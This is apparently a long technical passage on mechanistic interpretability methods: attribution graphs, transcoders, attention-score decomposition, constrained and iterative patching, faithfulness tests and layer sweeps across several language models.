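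A graph covers only one prompt. Researchers can also calculate the direct weight between any two features without a prompt, from what the first feature writes and the second reads, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights never affect the model. Restricting the features to those active on addition problems removed most of this interference, and the remaining connections were mostly easy to interpret. It is less clear how to do this for a topic with less obvious boundaries.

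### What "complete" leaves out

A graph can include every active feature and still miss the mechanism, partly because of error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a problem for safety work, which often focuses on unusual inputs.

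The graph also omits inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but a graph of active features does not include them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on either. Explanations that depend on inactive features therefore still require choosing a comparison prompt, which the method seemed to avoid.

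The most serious omission is the cause of the attention patterns. The graph takes these patterns as given, so it shows what a head copied but not why the head attended there. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the name was there to copy, but not that a head attended to it because it followed "Aunt".

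A multiple-choice question produced the same failure. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, from three dates. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options but did not explain why the model preferred B to A or C. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

A graph with frozen attention would also work badly for indirect object identification (IOI). It would include the copying of "Mary" but leave out the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name-mover heads' queries, which is easy to find with path patching.

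### Explaining where attention looks

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts to build features for attention. They first trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate an original layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the layer was too difficult to train. They had more success with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using weighted combinations of the original heads' attention patterns.

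In an 18-layer model, many multi-token transcoder features were easy to interpret, and those for induction relied mainly on known induction heads. Limiting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same reconstruction error. This is moderately good evidence that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads. If so, a circuit made of whole heads is too coarse. But multi-token transcoders take the original attention patterns as given, so they don't explain those patterns either.

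Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the attention score itself. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the residual stream at the query position, a fixed matrix W_QK, and the residual stream at the key position. If sparse autoencoders have split both streams into features, the main part of the score is

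Σ q(i) k(j) × f(i)ᵀ W_QK f(j), summed over all pairs i and j,

where q(i) and k(j) are the activations of features i and j at the query and key positions, and f(i) and f(j) are the directions of those features. The rest comes from bias and error terms. For example, if a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and the matrix term is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

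They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. This is hard in a transcoder graph, because two features can be many layers apart and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. So they put features on the residual stream at every layer, which means each edge crosses only one layer. But edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, and may describe only a narrow range around the prompt.

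These additions explain the "Aunt Sally" graph. Heads at the first "Sally" attend to the preceding "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles, and this attention marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. In the multiple-choice question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, and they respond more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. How the model identifies 1945 as correct remains unclear because error nodes obscure the inputs to those features.

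The method also revealed a mechanism that the researchers did not expect. Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is a given colour, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and another set does so if they clash. The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected that the model might first recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. A researcher who patched only those expected steps would have had trouble finding the mechanism.

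A position's score alone does not explain why a head attends to it rather than to another position, because the softmax depends on differences between scores. A pair of features that adds 3 to every option's score does not change the relative attention the options receive. To explain why a head attends to B, researchers have to compare B's score with those of A and C, which so far they do by hand.

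### Complete replacement models

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces the attention layer. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train thousands of small heads to imitate the original ones. Only a few of the new heads are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction, much as a transcoder feature does.

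In February 2026, according to the release notes of its software library *Llamascopium*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models, which have sparse substitutes for both attention and MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs based on this kind of replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that an attention node in these graphs comes with a list of the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. The original induction and multiple-choice graphs lacked this information.

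"Complete" means that every type of layer has a substitute, not that the substitutes are exact. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that in every layer of a chess model, the average length of the error was below 30% of the average length of the output, and the substitutes explained more than 60% of the variance. The second figure looks worse because variance excludes the constant part of the output, which is easy to reproduce. Explained variance was lowest in the middle layers, especially for attention. Adding attention features fills a gap in the graph, but each imperfect substitute also adds error.

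*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* analyzes the original model rather than a substitute. Its method, ACC++, uses a single run to identify low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. This method has no reconstruction error to account for, but it also lacks a dictionary of features with labels that carry over from prompt to prompt.

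### Graphs of neurons and of sparser models

The graph may not need transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder when they simply set all neurons below a threshold to zero. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that with a better attribution method, neuron circuits could be as sparse and faithful as circuits of learned features.

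In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features. This worked badly until they trained one linear map per layer to correct the output. The predictions were then closer to the original model's than with transcoders, measured by KL divergence, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the linear maps were trained partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas standard transcoder training targets only reconstruction and sparsity.

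Many transcoder features were also close copies of single neurons. In 13 open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as a copy if both what it read and what it wrote closely matched the same neuron. These copies were rare in early layers but made up about half of all feature activations in late ones. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder except one, where the share was about 38%.

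The other features were less stable. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed, just 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of these were neuron copies. A node in an attribution graph may therefore depend as much on the training run as on the model. However, transcoders did much better than neurons at detecting specific two-word phrases. The transcoder feature that best detected a phrase was active on it for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, while the best neuron was active for almost none. Neurons seem a reasonable choice for late layers, while transcoders seem more useful for early layers and narrow concepts.

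Replacement scores do not consistently favor transcoders over neurons. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope family of transcoders scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features did not. A score is informative only alongside the number of active units, because a graph that includes every neuron leaves nothing for the error nodes and so scores a perfect 1, but is too large to read.

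Other researchers simplify the graph by changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training a model so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens. To account for 90% of the attention behind an average edge, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than GPT-2. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours.

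In a weight-sparse model, most weights are zero, so each neuron connects directly to only a few others. Lin and colleagues released a viewer for one such model, which OpenAI trained on Python code, and warned that the work was not yet fully validated. One neuron in the model activates negatively for the function "sorted" and positively for the keyword "for". Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are trying to interpret single weights in this model by setting each to zero and recording which inputs are affected. They want a short program that predicts when a given weight matters, which is a much stricter standard than a verbal label.

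In both cases the graph describes the sparse model, and an ordinary model may solve the task differently. A researcher who wants to explain a model already in use still has to approximate it.

### Recent gains in completeness

The newest transcoders leave somewhat less to the error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) found that some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten active features in every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. The method fixes the total number of active features per token at 360 but lets the layers compete for them. Most of layers 10 to 22 ended up with 12 to 14 active features each, and the last layer with fewer than one on average. The scores in the table are averages over 100 prompts.

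| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance (%) | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.6 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| 360 features shared across layers | 360 | 27.1 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Sharing the features raised the replacement score by 0.04, so the share of influence that starts at error nodes fell from 42% to 38%. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give the graph more routes that avoid error nodes. These scores are not comparable with the 0.61 and 0.80 from the 18-layer model, because the models differ and those two scores come from a single prompt.

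Zhuo and colleagues found that larger transcoders leave less variance unexplained, but the improvement is slow. Unexplained variance falls in proportion to m^(−0.16), where m is the number of features per layer, so doubling m lowers it by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

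## Checking a computational graph against the original model

The local replacement model behind an attribution graph can match the original model's output on a prompt but respond differently when an internal value changes. Suppose the original multiplies two internal values, the replacement adds them, and both values are 2 on the prompt. Both models output 4. If we set one value to 0, the original outputs 0 and the replacement outputs 2. Researchers therefore test a path in the graph by changing something inside the original model and checking whether the result matches what the graph implies.

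Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the two models respond to the same perturbations. They point out that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data could have learned a different function from the original, and that the difference might show up only on unusual inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more broadly that if matching outputs are enough to make a transcoder faithful, then two different mechanisms that always give the same outputs are equally faithful, even if the transcoder's readable parts correspond to nothing in the original. Interventions partly answer this objection because researchers measure their effect on the original model's output, but the features still come from the transcoder.

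### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so a researcher has to decide where to change it. Changing it at a single layer would test only part of an edge, because an edge adds up everything the feature writes on the way to its target. Constrained patching instead covers a range of layers:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record the attention patterns and the output of every MLP.
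2. Choose a feature, a steering factor M by which to multiply its activation, and the last layer of the range.
3. Run the model again with the recorded attention patterns. At each layer in the range, replace the MLP's output with the recorded output plus the change in what the feature writes there.
4. After the last layer of the range, let the model's own MLPs compute as usual.
5. Compare the activations of later features, and the output probabilities, with those from the first run.

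If the feature reads at layer k and has activation a, the new MLP output at a layer l in the range is

y′(l) = y(l) + (M − 1) a W_dec(k→l),

where y(l) is the recorded output and W_dec(k→l) is the direction in which the feature writes to that layer. A factor of 0 removes the feature. In most of their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues use −1, which reverses the feature's sign and so changes the MLP outputs by twice as much as removing it.

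A simpler method is to run the model normally and add the feature's change at every layer, but this can count the effect twice. Suppose the layer 2 MLP writes 1, the layer 3 MLP copies that 1, and a single feature accounts for both. Removing the feature should leave 0 at each layer. If we subtract 1 at layer 2 and let layer 3 recompute, layer 3 writes 0, so subtracting 1 there as well leaves −1. Constrained patching subtracts 1 from the recorded output of layer 3 and gets 0. The double counting can become quite large over more layers.

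Fixing the MLP outputs also limits which effects the experiment can measure. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, a patch to a layer 1 feature can change a feature that reads at layer 3, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 overwrite much or all of that change's later effects. The range also can't extend to the end of the model, because every MLP output would then be fixed and the experiment would not test how the model responds.

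### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets an intervention affect later features within the range of layers. After a change at layer 1, the transcoder recomputes the features that read from the residual stream at layer 2, then those at layer 3, and so on. At the end of the range, the researcher inserts the resulting residual stream into the original model, which computes the remaining layers.

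Iterative patching captures the knock-on effects that constrained patching overwrites, but errors build up because the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the residual stream. Within the patched range, these effects also come from the transcoder rather than the original MLPs, so they can't show that the original model lacks the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing edges. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for models of up to 14 billion parameters, uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option, so anyone who tests a graph with the library should check which one is running.

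### Which predictions carry weight

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C, which raises the logit of token X. If we inhibit A in the original model, B will almost certainly fall, because with attention frozen, B's input is a linear sum of the outputs of earlier layers, and the patch changes A's part of that sum. If the patching range ends at the layer where B reads its input, B is guaranteed to fall. Confirming a direct edge this way therefore provides almost no evidence.

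The effects on C and X are the part of the experiment to look at, because they appear only if the original MLPs pass on the change in B. If B were an artefact of the transcoder, the original MLPs might not respond to it, and C would not change.

With attention frozen, patching also cannot reveal effects that come from changing where heads attend. The graph leaves out the same effects, so the patching results can match the graph even when those effects are important.

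### The acronym example

The 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG" with 99% probability. In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's initial in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" has very little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its influence is mainly through attention.

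Ameisen and colleagues patched groups of similar features together. Applying a factor of −1 to the "Group" features lowered the probability of "DAG" to 1%. The most probable output became "ADA" at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. The graph implies that the output should lose the G and keep the D and the A, as it did. However, "ADA" puts the D and the A in different places from the ones the features supposedly promote, so the result supports the separate paths more than the exact labels. Inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "DA", where the two paths converge.

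For a more specific test, Ameisen and colleagues kept the start of the range at layer 1 and varied the end. In the graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through acronym features in layers 13 and beyond, which promote "A" in its position, "DA" and "DAG". If the graph is right, the effect on "DAG" should level off before layer 13, because by then the patch has changed nearly all of the later features' input. The effect should then shrink as the range extends into those later layers, because their MLP outputs are now fixed and cannot change in response to the patch. As predicted, patches were most effective when the range ended before the acronym features.

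Any indirect effect would shrink somewhat as the range gets longer, because a longer range holds more of the model fixed. The evidence for the graph is that the decline starts around the predicted layer. Sweeps in an unmodified model need a different interpretation, because all later MLPs can still change in response to an ordinary patch.

The graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" predicts that the routes from "sport" and "Michael Jordan" to the answer are largely independent. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group of features. Suppressing the basketball features between the name and the answer also had a large effect.

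### Two routes in addition

For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku separates the last digit of the sum from its approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the last-digit features on either number suppressed the whole last-digit route, including the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 and the features for sums that end in 5, but left the features for the size of the sum mostly intact. Suppressing the low-precision features for the two numbers had the opposite effect.

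When the researchers suppressed the feature for a final 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence instead of 95. When they suppressed the feature for a final 9, it answered 91. The first result would make sense if the other route preserved the tens digit while the last digit became that of 9 + 9 = 18, but the same reasoning predicts 92 for the second, since 6 + 6 = 12. The researchers warn against taking this explanation for 98 too seriously. The better evidence is that each patch damaged one route and mostly spared the other, which a general disruption of the model would probably not have done.

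Interventions later in the calculation produced less regular errors. Suppressing the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and suppressing the features for a sum ending in 95 spread them more widely. The second result makes sense if the remaining features specify only the rough size of the sum.

### Tests on many features at once

Case studies like these may make the method look better than it is, because researchers choose which examples to present. Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. They ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. A feature's influence in the graph, which counts indirect paths, predicted this effect better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone.

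They also tested the influence of one feature on another. They ablated each feature from the layer where it reads through two layers later, then recorded the change in every downstream feature as a fraction of that feature's original activation. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the size of this change averaged 0.72. In three graphs they plotted, few feature pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

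A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graph identifies which features affect which, but weaker evidence about what those effects are. Influence has no sign, so the test used absolute values and would have counted a prediction as successful even if the feature excited a target that the graph shows it inhibiting. Direct edges between some of the pairs probably also raise the correlation, since the patch would confirm them almost automatically.

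The strictest test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The researchers froze attention in both models, made the same change at one token position, and subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones. They then compared the two models' difference vectors at each later layer in two ways. Cosine similarity measures whether the vectors point in the same direction, and 1 is a perfect match. Normalised mean squared error also depends on their lengths, and 0 is a perfect match.

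One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4,

so the error at this point is about what the difference in direction alone would produce.

The discrepancies compound over later layers, so predictions are reasonably good for a few layers and much worse after many. The predicted direction of the effect gradually becomes less accurate, while its predicted size can be far off, especially with larger transcoders. Ordinary per-layer transcoders have the same problem. Their cosine similarities were broadly similar, and their errors were lower after one layer but grew slightly faster in the largest versions.

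The results also depend on the kind of change. The researchers tried changes in random directions, changes in the directions that features read, and changes to earlier features. They consider the last kind the most natural, because the model may hardly use a random direction, and the replacement model is unusually sensitive to directions that features read.

### Why the size of the effect goes wrong

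Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes much of the error in size. The original model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's norm before passing it to each layer. The local replacement model keeps that number fixed at its value from the unperturbed run.

Suppose normalisation divides the stream by its length, and a patch adds (0, 4) to a stream of (3, 0). The patched stream (3, 4) has length 5, so the next layer of the original model receives 4 / 5 = 0.8 in the second coordinate. The replacement model still divides by the unpatched length, 3, so its next layer receives 4 / 3 ≈ 1.33, which is about 67% too high. The gap can widen if later layers amplify the change.

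Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay seems hard to reconcile with the success of the case studies. Part of the explanation is surely that the case studies are an easier test. They usually involve patching several features together and checking whether other groups, or the output, move in the right direction, whereas the graph in principle implies how much any feature will change after a patch to any other at any layer. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

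### Oversized steering factors

If a graph captured a mechanism completely, setting the relevant features to zero should remove their contribution. But Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed much. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation. In the sweep of the "Analytics" features, they used a factor of 10 in the negative direction.

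They think the patches only partly capture the mechanisms. Constrained patching stops at one layer, so it misses whatever the feature writes to later layers. A group may also leave out other features that do the same job. Groups also differ in strength. In the acronym graph, the group that promotes "A" in its position has one feature, while the group that promotes "D" has six. Suppressing the "A" group at −1 barely affected the output, but suppressing it at −5 visibly did.

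These explanations are plausible, but large factors still weaken the evidence because they may activate pathways that the model does not normally use. Transcoder features are never negative on real inputs, so even a factor of −1 pushes the model towards a state that the transcoder could not represent. At −10, the change is eleven times as large as the change from removing the feature. It would help to also report the effects of setting each group to zero and of making an equally large change in a random direction.

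Another choice biases the test towards confirmation. For each group in the acronym example, the researchers tried several end layers and reported the one that suppressed the answer most. Trying several makes sense because a range that ends too late blocks the effect under study. But picking the largest of several results overstates the typical effect and makes the reported result more likely to be due to chance. Reporting the results for every end layer tested, as they did for the "Analytics" features, avoids this, as would choosing the end layer from the graph before running the patch.

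### Independent replications

Hanna and colleagues, in a joint review with researchers from five organisations, report that replications of circuit tracing reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense and contained expected mechanisms, unexpected ones, and parts that nobody could interpret. Most of this work used smaller models with simpler behaviours.

The review also describes how a graph can be right about each prompt and still misrepresent the model. Other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task show lookup-table features for particular combinations of numbers. Transcoder training rewards accurate reconstruction but not preserving the shape of the representation, so a transcoder can break a smooth curve into many separate features.

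GPT-2 small's Greater-Than task allows a comparison with a mechanism found in earlier work, in which MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It found relevant features, but they did not work quite like the neurons. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promoted large numbers largely regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted endings from about 10 to 30.

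Together, such narrow features could produce the same behaviour as the neurons. The researchers selected the features from a graph of a single prompt, so one would expect them to suit that prompt's starting year. The researchers also measured what each feature writes towards the output on its own, which leaves out its interactions with other features.

### What the graph scores can detect

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores depend on the error nodes and don't measure whether the original model would respond to a patch as the graph implies.

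Replacement and completeness scores can reveal that a transcoder no longer fits its model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a model's weights and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06, so the replacement score is evidently more sensitive to the mismatch. Neither score changed much on prompts about related but unedited facts. Further training of the transcoder on general text did not restore the replacement score.

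A transcoder that reconstructs everything perfectly gives no such warning, even if it gets the mechanism wrong. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network built by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

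where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Exactly one of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same holds for g and h with c and d. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A graph of this transcoder goes directly from the inputs to the answer, omitting the step where the network combines e, f, g and h. Its error nodes are empty because there is no reconstruction error.

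Constrained patching could expose the mistake, but only if the patched range ends at the first layer. On an input where e and g are 1, removing the active lookup feature at the first layer only makes the intermediate values fall to 0. The real second layer then recomputes, and i falls from 1 to 0. If the transcoder were right, i would stay at 1, because the feature writes it directly at the second layer, which the patch does not touch. If the range also includes the second layer, i falls to 0 in both the patched model and the transcoder's prediction, so the patch appears to confirm the graph.

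The training objective encourages such shortcuts. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together, so letting an active first-layer feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty. Two vectors of length 1 joined together have a length of √2 ≈ 1.41, whereas two separate features would contribute 1 each. Skipping the intermediate feature therefore gives a smaller penalty than representing it.

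It is less clear how often this happens in language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had active features spread roughly evenly across layers. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the top answer with a cross-layer transcoder, while the contribution built up steadily across layers with per-layer transcoders. Both results fit the shortcut explanation, but they would also be expected if the cross-layer features were only removing repetition, as intended.

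Readers disagreed about whether a shortcut matters if it never gives a wrong prediction. One commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it causes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ inside, as when one model multiplies by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. Testing whether a model carries out an intermediate step therefore requires intervening on that step, because matching outputs are not enough.

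## Choosing the layer and reading effects across depth

The same patch can change the model's answer at one layer and have no effect at another, so researchers often run a layer sweep, repeating one intervention at every layer and comparing the effects. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, describes line plots of effect against layer as the conventional way to report patching results.

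### What any sweep will show

Parts of such a plot follow from the architecture, so they don't support any particular hypothesis. Suppose two prompts differ only in a single token, the name of a landmark, and both end in "is in". A researcher copies the whole residual vector at one position from the source prompt's run into the other run. A score of 1 means the patch turns the output into that of the source prompt, and 0 means it leaves the output unchanged.

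| Patched position | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 1 | 0 |
| Final token, "in" | 0 | 1 |

Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the landmark, so copying its vector amounts to typing the other landmark. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final token's vector alone, so copying that vector copies the answer. The zeros are also uninformative, because the final token is "in" in both prompts and starts with the same vector, and the landmark's vector is not used after the last layer. An untrained network with random weights would produce the same four scores, as long as its outputs on the two prompts differed.

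The curves can vary between these endpoints. If the landmark's score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 between layers 14 and 18, attention heads in those layers have probably moved the information to other positions. A sharp fall leaves fewer layers to search for those heads, and a temporary rise in the score at a third position suggests that the information passes through that position along the way.

A layer can also score high without computing anything itself, because the patched vector includes the contributions of all earlier layers. Patching only what the layer adds is a narrower test. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, compares patching a layer's attention output before it joins the residual stream with patching the full stream afterwards. At corrupted positions in layer 0, most of the effect came through the skip connection, so that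 layer mainly passed the clean value along.

### From the changed token to the final one

Sweeps on many tasks show effects moving from the changed token to the final token in later layers. When Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL, they found strong effects at the last token of the subject in the middle layers and at the end of the prompt in the late layers. They regarded only the effects at the subject as a discovery, for the reason given above.

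*Spontaneous Context Restoration* reports the same shift. Corrupted positions had the largest effects in early layers, and by the late layers nearly all the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The study analysed that position separately from the other clean ones, which is sensible because its late effects are guaranteed. The study measured the average absolute change in the correct token's logit, so the results show how much each position affects that logit but not in which direction.

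Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, located the shift more precisely. They used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from January is", with every combination of twelve months and twelve intervals, on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their input-centred intervention adds a vector to the token "January", namely

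V = (average state of "February" tokens) − (average state of "January" tokens),

with both averages taken at the layer under test. If it works, the answer moves from March to April. Their output-centred intervention instead acts on the final token. It adds the difference between the average final-token state on prompts that the model answers with April and on those that it answers with March. They scored both by how far the logit of the new answer rose relative to that of the old one.

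Input-centred interventions had their main effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and output-centred ones in the last third. Changing the interval instead of the month gave the same early pattern, so the result does not depend on the input and the answer both being months.

The endpoints of these curves are again unsurprising. The output-centred intervention fails in early layers because it adds very little there. The final token is always "is", so the difference between the two averages is zero before the first layer and still small in the first few layers. The flat start of the curve therefore doesn't show that a stronger push towards April would have no effect in those layers. The sharpness of the transition and its position at about two-thirds of the depth are more interesting, because the architecture does not require either.

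Haim and McNamee also tried changing only a state's direction or only its length. Changing the direction of the final token's state still shifted the answer in late layers, while changing only its length had almost no effect at any layer. Changing only the direction of the month token's state had little effect, even in early layers. This is puzzling because, near the input, giving one month's vector the direction of another should be close to swapping the words.

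### Four claims about robustness

Papers often call an effect robust across layers, which can mean at least four things.

| Claim | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| The exact layer does not matter | Make the same intervention at other layers |
| The change persists | Intervene once and measure internal states at later layers |
| The output withstands damage | Remove or distort part of the model at one depth and compare outputs |
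| The pattern recurs | Repeat the sweep on other tasks and models |

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. For example, Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found that adding a direction changed a model's moral judgements at ten different layers. Removing that direction at layer 10 had almost no selective effect, so the model evidently responds to the direction without depending on it.

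### Moving the intervention to another layer

Shi distinguishes between the layers where a direction can be found and the layers where adding it changes a model's judgements. The direction separates questions about rules ("Given the social rule that…") from questions about outcomes. A linear classifier could recover it at nearly every layer of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether a direction found at one layer also has an effect at others, Shi took the direction from layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and added it to the final token at each layer from 6 to 15. At all ten layers, the effect on judgements differed significantly between the two kinds of question (p < 0.0001).

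This shows that the effect does not depend on one carefully chosen layer, but the ten results are not independent. A vector added at layer 6 stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it, so much of it is still there at layer 10. A low p-value is also a poor measure of how strong the effect was at each layer. Shi left out the other 18 layers because the direction separated the two kinds of question less well there, so the experiment can't show where steering stops working.

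*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests patches across all layers of a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters, at an early stage of training. The patch replaces the residual state at the second mention of a name with the state from a prompt that has a different name there. The study patched four separate bands of three layers and found a positive effect in every band, but a weaker one in the last. A weaker effect is expected there because information at the second mention can reach the final token only through attention, and few attention layers remain.

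Shi, like Haim and McNamee, steered the final token of a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, but different layers worked in the two studies. Shi's steering worked between about a fifth and just over half of the way through the network, while Haim and McNamee's worked mainly in the last third. This is probably because the vectors represent different things. Shi's vector represents how the question was put, which later layers still have to turn into a judgement. Haim and McNamee's represents the answer itself, which the final token holds only near the end of the network. The best layer for steering therefore depends on the variable being steered as well as the token position.

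### How long a change persists

Persistence concerns what happens inside the original model after a single change, which is separate from how a replacement model's predictions become less accurate over several layers. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) measured persistence in a vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a grid of patches. Sanghavi trained a linear probe at every layer to estimate each patch's distance from the camera. For 20 pairs of images with very different distances, Sanghavi replaced only the component along the probe's direction at one layer and recorded how far later probes' estimates moved towards those for the other image. The effects are scaled so that the effect at the patched layer is 1.

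| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | – | 0.483 |

A change at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later, while a change at layer 1 kept only 12%. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer instead of just carrying it forward.

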